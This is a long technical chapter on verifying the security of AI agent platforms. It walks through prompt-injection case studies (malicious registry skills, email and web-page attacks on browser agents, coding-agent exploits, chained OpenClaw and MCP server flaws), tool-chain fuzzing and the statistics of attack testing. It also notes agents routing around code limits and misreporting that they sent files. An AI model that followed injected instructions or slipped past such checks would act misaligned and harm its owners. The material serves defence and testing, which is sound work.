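The label becomes much more useful when code outside the model acts on it. For example, the tool runner could hold any "send mail" call for confirmation if the context window contains a message from another session. That rule would work even if the model ignored every label. It would also interrupt many harmless tasks, and the information-flow defences in a later section are meant to reduce those interruptions.

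Even an accurate label may give only the last step of a message's journey. If a web page's text passes through session A to session B, "from session A" is true but hides the web page. A safer rule would give the message the trust level of the least trusted text in session A's context window:

*trust(message)* = min *trust(x)*, over all *x* that session A had read.

The same applies to notes. When the example platform saves the plumber's due date, the memory store has to copy the email's label to the note.

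### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw users share skills on ClawHub, a public registry. A skill is supposed to change what the agent does, so the platform cannot protect itself by treating its text only as data. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw installed skills without checking a signature and put their text into the context window without distinguishing the operator's instructions from a third party's.

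Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills on the registry and reported at the start of February 2026 that 341 of them, or 12 percent, were malicious. It linked 335 of those to a single campaign, so the figure mostly reflects one group's activity. In a count from early 2026 that Wang and colleagues cite, Cisco found at least one vulnerability in 26 percent of about 31,000 publicly available agent skills, a sample that went well beyond ClawHub. A vulnerable skill may come from an honest but careless author, so the two percentages shouldn't be added or compared.

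Suwansathit and colleagues analyzed a malicious skill that supposedly fetched data from Yahoo Finance but had no financial function. Its instructions listed a helper program as a prerequisite and included where to download it. An agent that loaded the skill would pass these instructions on to the owner, who had good reason to trust their own assistant. Once the owner ran the program, the attacker could run code on the owner's computer.

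OpenClaw's command policy could not block the program because the owner ran it, not the agent. The owner was in effect the deputy. A sandbox around the agent wouldn't have helped either.

Scanning the skill's files for malicious code failed because they didn't contain any. The Windows version pointed to an encrypted archive and a separate loader on another site. The macOS version pointed to a page with a command that fetched the real program from a third place. A scanner could examine only a short text about a prerequisite, which many legitimate skills also have. The author could also have replaced the program after a scan without changing the skill.

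A scanner that follows links would catch more, but it would check only what the linked site serves at that moment, and the site may serve the owner something different. A reviewer is more likely to catch the problem by comparing the skill with its stated purpose. Fetching share prices doesn't require the owner to run an unknown program, and a finance skill that cannot fetch a price is suspicious. The reviewer should list every outside address and program the skill asks for, then try the skill in a disposable sandbox and read what the agent tells its user. This takes time for each skill and each update, so the section on third-party components also covers vetting and pinning.

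### The demonstrations of July and August 2026

In the summer of 2026, several research teams demonstrated attacks on agents from the largest AI companies. Like those about the hosted platforms, most of these findings come from security companies and don't show how often such attacks happen.

The most complete attack on a browser agent targeted Claude in Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's model read and operate web pages. Zenity Labs sent the victim one email. When the victim asked the agent to summarize recent mail, the agent ran the attacker's code, which copied the inbox. In further tests, the researchers shared every file in the victim's Google Drive with an outside account. They also took over accounts on Slack, X and Claude's own website, which was possible because all three services send login codes or links by email.

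Zenity Labs reports that the attack also worked in the extension's mode that asks before acting. The tool that runs code on a page didn't need the user's approval for each site. For the Drive attack in this mode, the victim still had to approve a plan that included the Drive website. The plan looked reasonable, but the need to approve it seems hard to reconcile with Zenity's claim that its attacks need "zero human intervention".

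Zenity Labs had reported the attack in December 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic closed the first report as "Informative" and ruled the second ineligible for its disclosure programme. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* described the problem as still unpatched when the details came out in August. The dispute is more about whether the attack counts as a vulnerability than whether it works, a distinction OpenClaw's maintainers also drew.

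The same team attacked Atlas, OpenAI's browser, by planting a comment under a popular post on X. When a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread, Atlas sent phishing messages to all the user's WhatsApp contacts. In a second attack, Atlas filled an Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's.

Atlas had several defences against this. Separate filters checked for malicious pages, injected instructions and unwanted actions on sensitive sites, and its standing instructions required it to confirm before sending a message. All of these depended on a model's judgement, and the researchers got past each one. A limit in Atlas's code still kept it from pressing Amazon's final purchase button, but Atlas then got the order placed by asking Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to do it.

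The code limiting the button was sound, but it ensured only that Atlas never presses that button, whereas the user needs Atlas never to buy anything without their consent. OpenAI acknowledged "meaningful risks" in February 2026 but has not released a patch. Zenity Labs considers that fair, because the browser is meant to read pages and act on them.

OpenAI did fix a different attack on Atlas that summer. PointGuard AI's *BioShocking Tricks AI Browsers Into Handing Over User Passwords* describes how the security company LayerX got six AI browsers and extensions to copy the user's credentials to an attacker by presenting the interaction as a game. Anthropic's patch reportedly failed, Perplexity declined to act, and three smaller companies didn't reply.

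In July, Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could forge a click on Claude in Chrome and start one of nine built-in tasks, three of which read the user's mail, documents or calendar. Manifold classified this as prompt injection, but the label fits badly because the attacker supplies no misleading text and only chooses among nine prompts that Anthropic wrote. Claude in Chrome is still a confused deputy, though ordinary code can fix the flaw. According to The Hacker News (2026), which examined the extension itself, one added line would reject forged clicks, and the flaw is the same whichever Claude model the user selects.

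Anthropic had limited outside callers to those nine tasks in May, after an earlier report by LayerX. It closed Manifold's report because the earlier one already covered the underlying problem and remained open. It then marked its internal report on that problem as resolved, although the code hadn't changed by version 1.0.80 in July. Manifold scored the flaw 7.7 in the default mode, where the user still has to approve the task, and 9.6 where the user has switched approval off.

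Coding agents face the same problem when they read other people's code. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an exploit against Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex when developers use them to search for vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that the exploit worked on a default installation and only required the victim to run the agent in its automated review mode on a codebase with hidden instructions. This is a problem for defenders because they often need to review code that nobody trusts yet.

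At the Black Hat conference in August, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on three coding agents. He tested each agent in its default configuration on its maker's repository, where it ran in automated workflows with access to secrets such as passwords and keys. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports the following causes and fixes.

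| Agent | Cause | Vendor's change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A check treated an option as harmless text, but a later program ran it. Commands that needed no approval then leaked secrets | Anthropic removed shell access after the first finding and later added new security features |
| Gemini CLI | A program started by the agent could read secrets held by its parent process | Google scored the flaw 10 and redesigned the agent's trust model |
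| Codex | A first pass could write an instruction file that a second, more privileged pass trusted | OpenAI split the work into isolated jobs |

All three companies patched these flaws, and PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* found no confirmed widespread exploitation when the flaws became public. The attacks began with text in public issues and files, but the vendors fixed the flaws by changing what a misled agent could reach. Meged advises verifiers to find every label such as "safe" or "read-only" in a product and trace where it is used, in case a later component relies on it more than the original check justified.

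Fixes of this kind can also be too narrow. After a report from Zenity, Perplexity blocked its Comet browser from opening local files, but the researchers got around the block twice by writing the file's address differently. OpenClaw's network guard had failed in the same way.

### Whether better training can close this class

Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, complains in *PleaseFix* (Bargury, 2026) that browser makers' "main mitigation is model safety training". He regards the risks as design choices that better training won't remove. OpenAI thinks prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025).

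There is still a reasonable case for training models to resist these attacks. In the contest that OpenClaw's maintainers cite, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against one leading model as against another, so how a developer builds and trains a model clearly makes a difference. Nobody has proved that a model that always recognises a stranger's instruction is impossible. David C's argument that models lack a boundary between data and instructions shows that their design doesn't enforce one, but a model could still learn to respect it almost perfectly.

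A harder problem is that owners often want the agent to follow instructions it finds in data. A user who asks Atlas to sign up for a newsletter wants it to follow the sign-up page's instructions to enter an address and confirm it. Zenity Labs' attack worked by presenting the harmful steps as part of the sign-up. Even a model that perfectly separated the user's words from the page's would still have to decide which of the page's instructions the user would accept. People also get this wrong, for example when they pay forged invoices. A developer could eliminate this class of flaw through training only by producing a model that no attacker can deceive about what its user wants.

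Rarer attacks still leave victims when many agents read the same text. If a model resists 999 attempts in 1,000 and 20,000 agents read a planted comment, the expected number of victims is

20,000 × 0.001 = 20.

Even this may be too optimistic, because an attacker can buy the same product and practise in private until the wording works. The public comment would then succeed far more often than one time in 1,000. Zenity Labs worked through Atlas's defences this way, one at a time.

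Attempts at indirect prompt injection also seem to be increasing. SmarterArticles cites a report by the security company Check Point, whose systems detected about five times as many in May 2026 as in March. The May detections made up nearly 1 percent of the prompts it observed. Some of that increase could come from better detection, and the counts don't measure how many attempts succeeded.

How much a verifier should rely on the model's training therefore depends on the security claim. If the owner can accept an occasional false calendar entry, a well-trained model may be enough, provided that someone measures its failure rate now and again whenever the model changes. If the claim is that the platform never sends the tax return to a stranger, the verifier should assume that the model will eventually try to send it, and should look for the code that would block the attempt.

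## Failures that appear when sound components are joined

Suppose two tools on the example platform have passed every test a verifier ran. "Write file" can change files only in the assistant's working folder. The owner has restricted "run command" to a single command, which starts a backup script that the owner wrote. But the script is in the working folder, so a model that follows instructions in a stranger's email can replace the script's contents with the stranger's code and then run it, even though both tools stay within their restrictions.

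Testing each tool separately wouldn't reveal this mistake, because it comes from combining the tools. "Run command" is safe only if nobody but the owner can change the script, and "write file" doesn't ensure that. Computer scientists have studied such failures since the 1980s, originally for military computers that handled both secret and public information.

### Noninterference

Much of that research concerns noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. It means that one party's actions must not change what another can observe. On the example platform, the first party might be the owner, who works with private files, and the second might be a stranger who exchanges emails with the assistant.

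The definition is simplest for a system that always gives the same response to the same inputs. Let *s* be a sequence of inputs, *purge(s)* the same sequence without the owner's inputs, and *seen(s)* everything the stranger observes. The system satisfies noninterference if:

for every sequence *s*, *seen(s)* = *seen(purge(s))*.

This is stricter than most owners want. An owner who asks the assistant to send a tax return to an accountant wants the accountant to receive it, so a usable claim must state its exceptions.

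Agents can also respond differently to the same inputs. For systems with several possible outcomes, researchers use generalised noninterference, which McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, defines by comparing complete runs. For any two possible runs, there must be a possible run that combines the private inputs of one with everything the stranger sent and saw in the other. Its private outputs may differ from those in either original run. Whatever the stranger sees is then compatible with anything the owner might have done.

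The definition covers only what is possible, not how likely it is. Suppose an assistant replies "not today" to 99 percent of strangers when the owner is abroad and to 1 percent when the owner is at home. It could satisfy the definition even though that reply gives a burglar strong evidence that the owner is abroad.

### Two secure systems that leak when connected

*Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that when two systems that each satisfy generalised noninterference are connected, the combined system can fail it. Two components that count messages are enough to produce this failure.

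Component A receives secret messages and sends secret dummy messages at random. When it stops, it publishes whether the total number of secret messages it has sent and received is odd or even. A public observer who sees "odd" cannot tell whether anyone sent A a message, because one more dummy would have changed the result. Component B works the same way, and each component satisfies generalised noninterference on its own.

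Now connect them so that A's dummies go to B and B's go to A, and let both stop at the same moment, with no message in transit. Every dummy adds one to both counts. If *d* dummies pass between them, and somebody outside sends *e* secret messages to A and none to B, then:

(A's count) − (B's count) = (*d* + *e*) − *d* = *e*.

If one component publishes "odd" and the other "even", *e* must be odd, so the public learns that somebody sent A a secret message. Neither component has changed. The dummies are still random, but they no longer hide anything because they change both counts equally.

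*Multilevel Security*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, gives an example with a single encryption device. The device combines two secret bits, *H₁* and *H₂*, with a random bit *R* by an operation written ⊕, in which combining with the same bit twice has no effect. It publishes the result and sends *R* out on a secret channel. The public result reveals nothing without *R*. But if somebody connects the secret channel back to the second input, so that *H₂* = *R*, the device publishes

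*H₁* ⊕ *R* ⊕ *R* = *H₁*,

which is the secret itself.

Both examples involve feedback, in which a component's output affects its own later input. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition when there is no feedback, and gave a method for connecting systems safely when there is. Agent platforms have feedback by design, because tool results and saved notes go back to the model, so the proof for systems without feedback doesn't apply to them. Such a platform may still be secure, but proving noninterference for each module separately doesn't prove it for the whole.

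### Properties that survive

Some stricter properties do survive feedback. McLean compared several, including those below. The last two columns apply when both connected systems have the property.

| Property | What must be possible | One-way connection | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised noninterference | Combining one run's private inputs with another run's public activity | Survives | May fail |
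| Noninference | Removing all private activity from a run without changing its public activity | Survives | Survives |
| Separability | Combining all of one run's private activity with another run's public activity | Survives | Survives |

McCullough proposed a further security property, restrictiveness, that was meant to survive when systems are connected. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) reports that connecting restrictive systems produces a restrictive system. *On the Composition of Secure Systems* (Mantel, 2002) adds forward correctability to the properties that survive any connection.

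These guarantees have drawbacks. Separability prevents public events from affecting private ones, so a separable system couldn't send out a log of public events on a private channel. A separable assistant couldn't read a stranger's email and privately send the owner a summary. Noninference is too weak because it allows new private inputs to change what the public sees. McLean concludes that designers should avoid feedback wherever they can.

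Another option is to choose claims that are easier to combine. Mantel explains that noninterference concerns the whole set of a system's possible runs, which puts it outside the general theories of composition. Those theories cover claims that a single run can violate, such as "no mail goes to an unapproved address". In this approach, each component's specification states what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. The verifier then checks, for every connection from a component *X* to a component *Y*, that:

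*guarantee(X)* implies *assumption(Y)*.

In the backup example, "write file" guarantees that it changes only files in the working folder, and "run command" assumes that only the owner changes the script. The guarantee doesn't imply the assumption, so the check fails. The verifier has to count shared files as connections too, or the diagram will have no line between these two tools.

Components that each satisfy a permission rule can also defeat its purpose when connected. Anderson's chapter describes an American rule that certain computers could handle unclassified to secret material, or confidential to top secret, but never both unclassified and top secret. Connecting two approved computers at the secret level could still create a path between unclassified and top secret material. Meta's Rule of Two has a similar weakness. One agent might read web pages and send messages, while another reads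 private files and sends mail. Each has only two of the three properties the rule restricts, but if the web agent can message the other, a stranger's text can reach the agent that reads private files. The rule would prevent this only if the developer treated messages from the web agent as untrustworthy input.

There is no comparable theory for complete agent platforms. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) argue that defences designed for single points of attack rarely combine well, and they list compositional security as a topic for future research.

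### Three OpenClaw advisories that formed one path

OpenClaw's advisories include a real case of assumptions failing together. Suwansathit and colleagues combined three of the reported vulnerabilities, each rated moderate or high in severity, into a path from a single tool call to control of the owner's machine.

| Part of the platform | What its developers assumed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
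| Outgoing message code | Only trusted callers choose which gateway to connect to | The agent was also a caller |
| Tool that contacts the gateway | The address it receives belongs to a safe machine | No code checked the address |
| Gateway's handler for remote commands | Anyone who may run commands may also change the rules for approving them | A separate permission for changing those rules |

A prompt-injected model could make the platform connect to an attacker's machine as if it were the gateway. The platform sent its access token while connecting, so the attacker could use the token to log in to the real gateway as an operator. The attacker could then add programs to the approved list, and the next command would run with full privileges on the host.

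Suwansathit and colleagues point out that each assumption was reasonable when everyone behaved well. An operator who can run commands already has a lot of power, so letting the same person edit the approvals may have seemed harmless. It became unsafe when other parts of the platform could leak that operator's token.

The developers now restrict the address to the gateways in the owner's configuration, and the gateway no longer forwards commands that change approvals. Fixing the approvals alone would have blocked this attack path, but an attacker with a stolen token would still have had the operator's other powers. Fixing only one of the two address flaws might have left the other exploitable. The attacker also had to be able to reach the gateway, so an owner whose gateway accepts no outside connections was in less danger.

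### Claw Chain

In May 2026, the data security company Cyera published four more OpenClaw flaws that an attacker could combine. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) assumes the attacker already controls code inside the sandbox, for example through a malicious plugin or prompt injection.

| Flaw | Cause | Use in the attack | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44113 | A program can swap a file for a link after the platform checks it and before it reads it | Reading files outside the sandbox | 7.7 |
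| CVE-2026-44115 | The command check and the shell interpret some text differently | Revealing keys and passwords | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-44118 | The platform accepts a program's own statement that it acts for the owner | Gaining the owner's control over the gateway | 7.8 |
| CVE-2026-44112 | A program can redirect a file after the platform checks it and before it writes it | Leaving a way back in | 9.6 |

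An attacker can combine these flaws. CVE-2026-44118 requires a valid access token, which Cyera lists among the things an attacker can steal from the agent. The attacker can then use CVE-2026-44112 to change the platform's settings or future behaviour so that they keep their access.

Every component in Claw Chain had a flaw serious enough for its own CVE number, so it is weaker evidence than the backup example that correct parts can form an insecure whole. It does show why a severity score for one flaw can mislead. An owner who put off fixing CVE-2026-44118 because it only affects programs that already have a token would have overlooked how a program might get one.

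The maintainers fixed all four flaws in April, before Cyera published them. The fixed version is 2026.4.22, according to The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors*. Cyera cites two search services, one that found about 65,000 OpenClaw servers on the public internet and another that found about 180,000. The counts differ almost threefold and don't show how many servers ran a vulnerable version or gave an attacker the necessary foothold.

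### Two MCP servers

Separate products can also fail when combined, even when one of them works as intended. Git is a program that records the history of the files in a folder, called a repository. Anthropic publishes one MCP server that lets agents use Git and another, the Filesystem server, that lets them read and write files.

In *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, Cyata, which sells security for AI agents, describes three flaws in the server. The server never compared the folder in a request with the one the owner had configured. One of its tools could turn any folder into a repository, and another passed unchecked text to Git as an option. On its own, the server could therefore let a misled model read private files into its context window or delete files.

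To run their own code, attackers also needed to write to a repository's settings files, because some settings make Git start other programs. The Git server couldn't write the necessary settings, but the Filesystem server could, since it is built to write files. Git's developers had assumed that anyone who can write the settings is allowed to run programs, but the Filesystem server's developers had no reason to treat those settings differently from any other text. Cyata notes that many coding tools can write files without the Filesystem server. The example platform has "write file", so its owner could create the same combination by installing only the Git server, if it and "write file" could reach the same folder.

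Reviewers who judged the flaws separately could easily underestimate them. In June 2025, Anthropic classified Cyata's first report as informative. It reopened the case in July, after Cyata demonstrated file deletion and code execution, and released a fix in December. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) lists the flaw that let a tool create repositories anywhere as only medium severity. The developers removed the tool.

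Neither server's developers decide what else an owner installs, so the owner's verifier has to test the servers in the combination that will run, along with any file-writing feature built into the platform.

### How quickly the combinations multiply

The example platform has eight tools. Order matters, because writing a script and then running it is different from running it and then rewriting it. If no tool repeats, the numbers of possible sequences are:

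- Two tools: 8 × 7 = 56
- Three tools: 8 × 7 × 6 = 336
- Four tools: 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680

A verifier could consider 56 pairs by hand. The classification that gave 27 combinations for data theft also reduces the work, but it covers only one kind of harm. If the owner adds an MCP server with 12 tools, the platform grows from 8 tools to 20, and the number of ordered triples rises about 20-fold, from 336 to 6,840.

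Each sequence can also take many possible arguments. For example, "write file" followed by "run command" is harmless if the file is a shopping list but dangerous if it is the backup script. No verifier can test every combination, so automated tools first have to discard most of the sequences.

### How tools search for dangerous sequences

Static taint tracking examines code without running it. The analyst lists sources, where outsiders' data enters, and sinks, operations that could cause harm, such as starting a shell command. The tool follows each value from one variable or function to the next and reports any route from a source to a sink that lacks an adequate check. It can find routes that no test has taken. VIPER-MCP, for example, used taint tracking to find unsafe source-to-sink routes inside individual MCP servers.

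A value passed from one tool to another, however, goes through the language model, where there is no ordinary code to follow. For example, "fetch page" returns text, and the model determines whether any of it becomes an argument to "write file". An analyser can only compare what one tool returns with what another accepts and report that a connection is possible. It therefore reports many sequences that no agent would carry out.

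Workflow fuzzing tests the remaining sequences by having a real agent carry out a whole sequence with hostile data in it, then checking whether the harmful effect occurred. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) combined the two techniques in a program that works in three steps.

**Finding the chains.** ChainFuzzer searches each tool's code for five kinds of dangerous operation. It selects a tool only if the tool's input can affect that operation, so a tool that always runs the same command doesn't count. It then works backwards to find other tools that could supply the input. The connection may be direct, as when a search tool returns an address and a download tool accepts one, or indirect, as when one tool saves a file and another later runs it. These rules are deliberately broad and produce too many chains, so a language model then discards those that no realistic task would need.

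On the example platform, ChainFuzzer would start from "run command". "Write file" could create a script for it to run, and "fetch page" or "read mail" could supply the script's text. That gives two three-tool chains to test.

ChainFuzzer writes a request that should lead the agent through a chain of tool calls, then runs it and records every call. If the agent leaves the chain, a language model identifies the cause, such as a file that didn't exist yet or the agent stopping to ask for permission. ChainFuzzer corrects that part of the request and tries again until the agent completes the chain five times in a row. In a sample of 200 chains, the original requests worked in 27 percent of runs and the corrected ones in 95 percent.

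**Testing for harm.** ChainFuzzer then puts hostile test data into the user's request or into outside content, such as a web page, and monitors the dangerous operation. If the model refuses, ChainFuzzer changes the form of the data and tries again. For 100 flaws it had already confirmed, the original data caused the harmful effect in 18 percent of attempts, and the altered versions in 89 percent. The 89 percent figure is probably higher than it would be for new flaws, because ChainFuzzer had already succeeded against these. The difference still shows that a tester who stops at the first refusal could miss a real flaw.

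### What ChainFuzzer found

Wu and colleagues used ChainFuzzer to test 20 popular open-source agent applications, including OpenClaw, AutoGPT and LangChain. Of the applications' 998 tools, 199 could pass input to a dangerous operation. ChainFuzzer found 2,388 candidate chains and reliable requests for 2,213 of them.

The average application had about 50 tools, and chains in a sample averaged 3.7 connections, or nearly five tools. Fifty tools can form about 254 million ordered sequences of five, but ChainFuzzer kept an average of only 119 chains per application.

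It confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of the 20 applications. Of these, 302 (83 percent) required more than one tool.

| Dangerous operation | From a malicious user | From outside content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a shell command | 82 | 39 | 121 |
| Contacting an internal network address | 44 | 53 | 97 |
| Running program code | 53 | 26 | 79 |
| Altering a database query | 29 | 16 | 45 |
| Running code in a page template | 17 | 6 | 23 |
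| Total | 225 | 140 | 365 |

How much the 225 flaws in the user column matter depends on who the users are. They could be serious for a hosted service that accepts requests from the public. On a personal assistant, the only user may be an owner who is already allowed to run commands, and under OpenClaw's trust model the owner's request wouldn't be an attack. The 140 flaws in the other column are more relevant to the example platform's claim about strangers who send content.

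Wu and colleagues give no false-positive rate for the 365 flaws. They did check the accuracy of the search for chains by reviewing the sample of 200 by hand, and 183 (91.5 percent) were correct in every connection. Each confirmed flaw comes with a record of the tool calls and evidence of the effect, which should exclude many errors. But for shell commands, the test succeeds whenever hostile text reaches the operation, so it would also flag a tool meant to run whatever command the user supplies. Ananto and colleagues excluded such cases from their ToFu results.

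Without its search for chains, ChainFuzzer found 63 flaws instead of 365, and they involved only three of the five kinds of operation. The comparison is with a reduced version of ChainFuzzer rather than another product, so the result may not hold for other single-tool testers. ToFu, for example, calls each tool directly with hostile arguments, so it might find that a tool runs unsafe commands even without tracing which other tools lead to it.

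The 365 flaws also end at no more than 199 tools, so many of them must share a dangerous operation. Wu and colleagues recommend restricting that operation, for example by allowing only a fixed command with checked arguments or a list of permitted network addresses. One such restriction can close every chain that ends there. The chains still show the developer how an outsider could reach the operation and which flaws to fix first.

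Removing either of the other two steps also reduced the number of flaws ChainFuzzer found, to 96 without corrected requests and to 132 without altered test data. The full test averaged 3.4 hours, 11,800 tool calls and about six million tokens per application, so a small team could repeat it before each major release.

### What these tools cannot see

ChainFuzzer checks for five kinds of technical damage, so it would miss many harmful uses of tools that work correctly. For example, stealing a tax return through "read file" and "send mail" involves no shell command, altered query or forbidden address. To detect this theft, the tester would have to add the owner's security claim to the fuzzer, perhaps with the unique-phrase test described earlier. The section on enforcing rules covers how to block such a sequence while the agent runs.

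Taint tracking also follows data more easily than influence. Suppose an email asks the assistant to delete the oldest invoice. The assistant looks up the file's name and passes it to a tool that deletes files. The name didn't come from the email, but the email caused the deletion. An analyser that only follows values from tool to tool would miss the connection.

Another limitation is that ChainFuzzer's requests direct the agent through the chain step by step, which an ordinary owner wouldn't do. A confirmed flaw therefore shows that an agent can follow the chain, but not that it is likely to during normal work. This is enough to show that a compromised model could exploit the flaw, but to show that a stranger could, the tester should repeat the attack with a request that a real owner might make. Wu and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as the agent's model, so the success rates may also differ for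 newer models.

Some attacks include steps outside the agent's tools. In the three-advisory path through OpenClaw, the attacker captured a token and then connected to the gateway from outside, which a fuzzer that watches only the agent's tool calls would not detect. Two of the Claw Chain flaws depend on changing a file after it is checked but before it is used, so an attack might fail in hundreds of test runs and succeed in the next. A chain that passes through a saved note and lasts several days is also easy to miss. ChainFuzzer can connect a tool that saves a file to one that reads it, but it triggers the whole chain with one request.

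The test environment also affects the result. Wu and colleagues note that a chain may fail only because the test machine blocks network requests or lacks a password. The same chain could succeed on the owner's machine if that machine has the password. The list of dangerous operations can also miss some of a platform's code. The list Wu and colleagues published contains only Python functions, while OpenClaw's own code is in TypeScript, so a low count for OpenClaw would be weak evidence that it is safe.

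Finally, a test result applies only to the set of tools tested. Adding a ninth tool to the example platform creates 168 new ordered triples, a 50% increase, even if the other eight stay the same. The section on third-party components and updates explains how to retest after such a change.

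## Attack testing and how many trials a claim needs

A fuzzer can show that a dangerous chain of tools exists. To find out whether a stranger could trigger one, testers attack the running platform and count how often they succeed. The attack success rate means little unless they also report what they attacked, how hard they tried and what they counted as a success.

### Designing the test

Testers begin with one of the security claims. For the claim about strangers, they can reuse the unique phrase planted in one of the owner's files. The attacker's goal is to get that phrase to a mailbox or web server that the testers control. Testers should write this goal down before the first attempt, or they may be tempted to explain away an awkward result, such as a leaked file name without the file's contents.

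They also fix the attacker's budget, which includes the number of attempts, the computing power and the information the attacker gets back. An attacker who can watch the assistant respond learns more from a failure than one who sends an email and hears nothing. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compared attackers who could and could not see a model's reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts in 73 percent of scenarios when its reasoning was hidden and in 61 percent when it was visible.

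The platform tested has to match the one the owner will run, with the same model version, settings, standing instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards. Professional testers can get this wrong. Anthropic did so in some of its system cards, which are its reports on tests of new models. According to its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, some results labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards came from models that could reason before answering, because a default setting had changed.

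Testers judge success by the effect on the system. A model may report that it has sent a file when the mail server rejected the message, or refuse a request after an earlier call has already carried it out. The testers therefore look for the phrase in the receiving mailbox and in the record of outgoing traffic. Published research offers limited help with this. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers. Of these, 66 percent concerned what the model takes in, including prompt injection, and only four papers (4.7 percent) concerned actions, such as misusing a tool or escaping a sandbox.

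An assistant that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so testers also measure how many ordinary tasks it completes in the same configuration. Suppose a new filter lowers the attack success rate from 4 percent to 1 percent but also lowers the task completion rate from 95 percent to 70 percent. The owner may well switch the filter off, and the test results would then no longer apply to the platform in use. Anthropic reports both measures when it tests how its coding agent handles harmful requests. Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, refused 90.3 percent of malicious requests and completed 98.4 percent of sensitive but permitted ones. Claude Opus 5 refused fewer malicious requests, 83.6 percent, and completed 99.7 percent of the permitted ones.

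### The same model in two frameworks

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows the need to test the exact combination of model and framework. The researchers ran 205 attack cases against OpenClaw and five products based on it. The cases fall into 13 categories, including lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to others on the same network. They tested OpenClaw once with GPT-5.4 mini and once with Kimi-K2.5, which allows one comparison between models. They also tested KimiClaw, a hosted service from Moonshot AI, with Kimi-K2.5, which allows one comparison between frameworks.

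| Category | Cases | Successes: OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 mini | Successes: OpenClaw, Kimi-K2.5 | Successes: KimiClaw, Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral movement | 12 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Running malicious code | 12 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Acquiring attack resources | 14 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Exploring the system | 29 | 16 | 14 | 20 |
| Stealing credentials | 14 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Sending data out | 15 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
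| All 13 categories | 205 | 40 | 50 | 84 |

With Kimi-K2.5 in both frameworks, lateral movement succeeded in 1 of 12 cases on OpenClaw (8.33 percent) and 8 of 12 on KimiClaw (66.67 percent). Twelve cases per framework are too few to justify two decimal places. The 95 percent confidence interval, which is the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with the result, is 0.2 to 38 percent for OpenClaw and 35 to 90 percent for KimiClaw.

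If the two frameworks were equally vulnerable, a gap this large would appear by chance about once in 100 comparisons. That is fairly good evidence of a real difference, though with 13 categories to look through, one striking gap is less surprising. The totals are more convincing, at 50 successes against 84, or 24 percent against 41 percent. (The published overall percentages fit a total of 206 cases, one more than the categories contain. The slip is harmless, but it's a reason to check the counts.)

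The cause of the difference is less certain. Wang, Gao and colleagues think KimiClaw coordinates tools more deeply, continues longer through multi-step tasks and allows more while running. They didn't switch these features off one at a time, so we can't separate their effects. KimiClaw also did better in two of the categories above. Its web page blocks messages containing certain sensitive terms before they reach the agent, which may have stopped some attacks.

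The wider ranking of the six products is harder to interpret because they didn't all use the same model. Overall attack success ranged from 16 percent for MaxClaw to 55 percent for QClaw, but a buyer cannot tell from those figures whether QClaw would still come last with a different model.

Most of the cases give the agent a harmful instruction directly, so they test whether it will refuse the person it is working for, not whether it will follow text hidden in an email. For the example platform, the results are useful evidence about attacks by the flatmate, who can message the assistant, but weak evidence about attacks by a stranger who can only email the owner.

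Many of the instructions also have innocent uses. All 14 reconnaissance cases succeeded on KimiClaw, and a typical one is displaying the machine's own network addresses. An owner trying to fix a broken connection would want the assistant to do that.

The evaluation produced "more than 1,200 rounds" of interaction. Running 205 cases once on each of six products would take 1,230 rounds, which suggests that most cases ran only once per product. Some attacks that were refused might have succeeded on a second attempt. In two cases, the researchers describe the failure as the model decoding a disguised command and planning to run it. A record of the command running would have been stronger evidence.

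### How many trials are enough

OpenClaw had no successful attacks in the 12 cases that involved running malicious code, but that doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened in the others. The chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

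(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If the true rate were above this bound, the testers would have had less than a 5 percent chance of such a clean result.

| Independent trials with no success | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The 12 cases would therefore be compatible with a success rate above one in five. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 percent, the testers need about 300 trials without a success, or 473 trials if one attack succeeds. In the earlier example of 3 successes in 200 attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is 3.8 percent.

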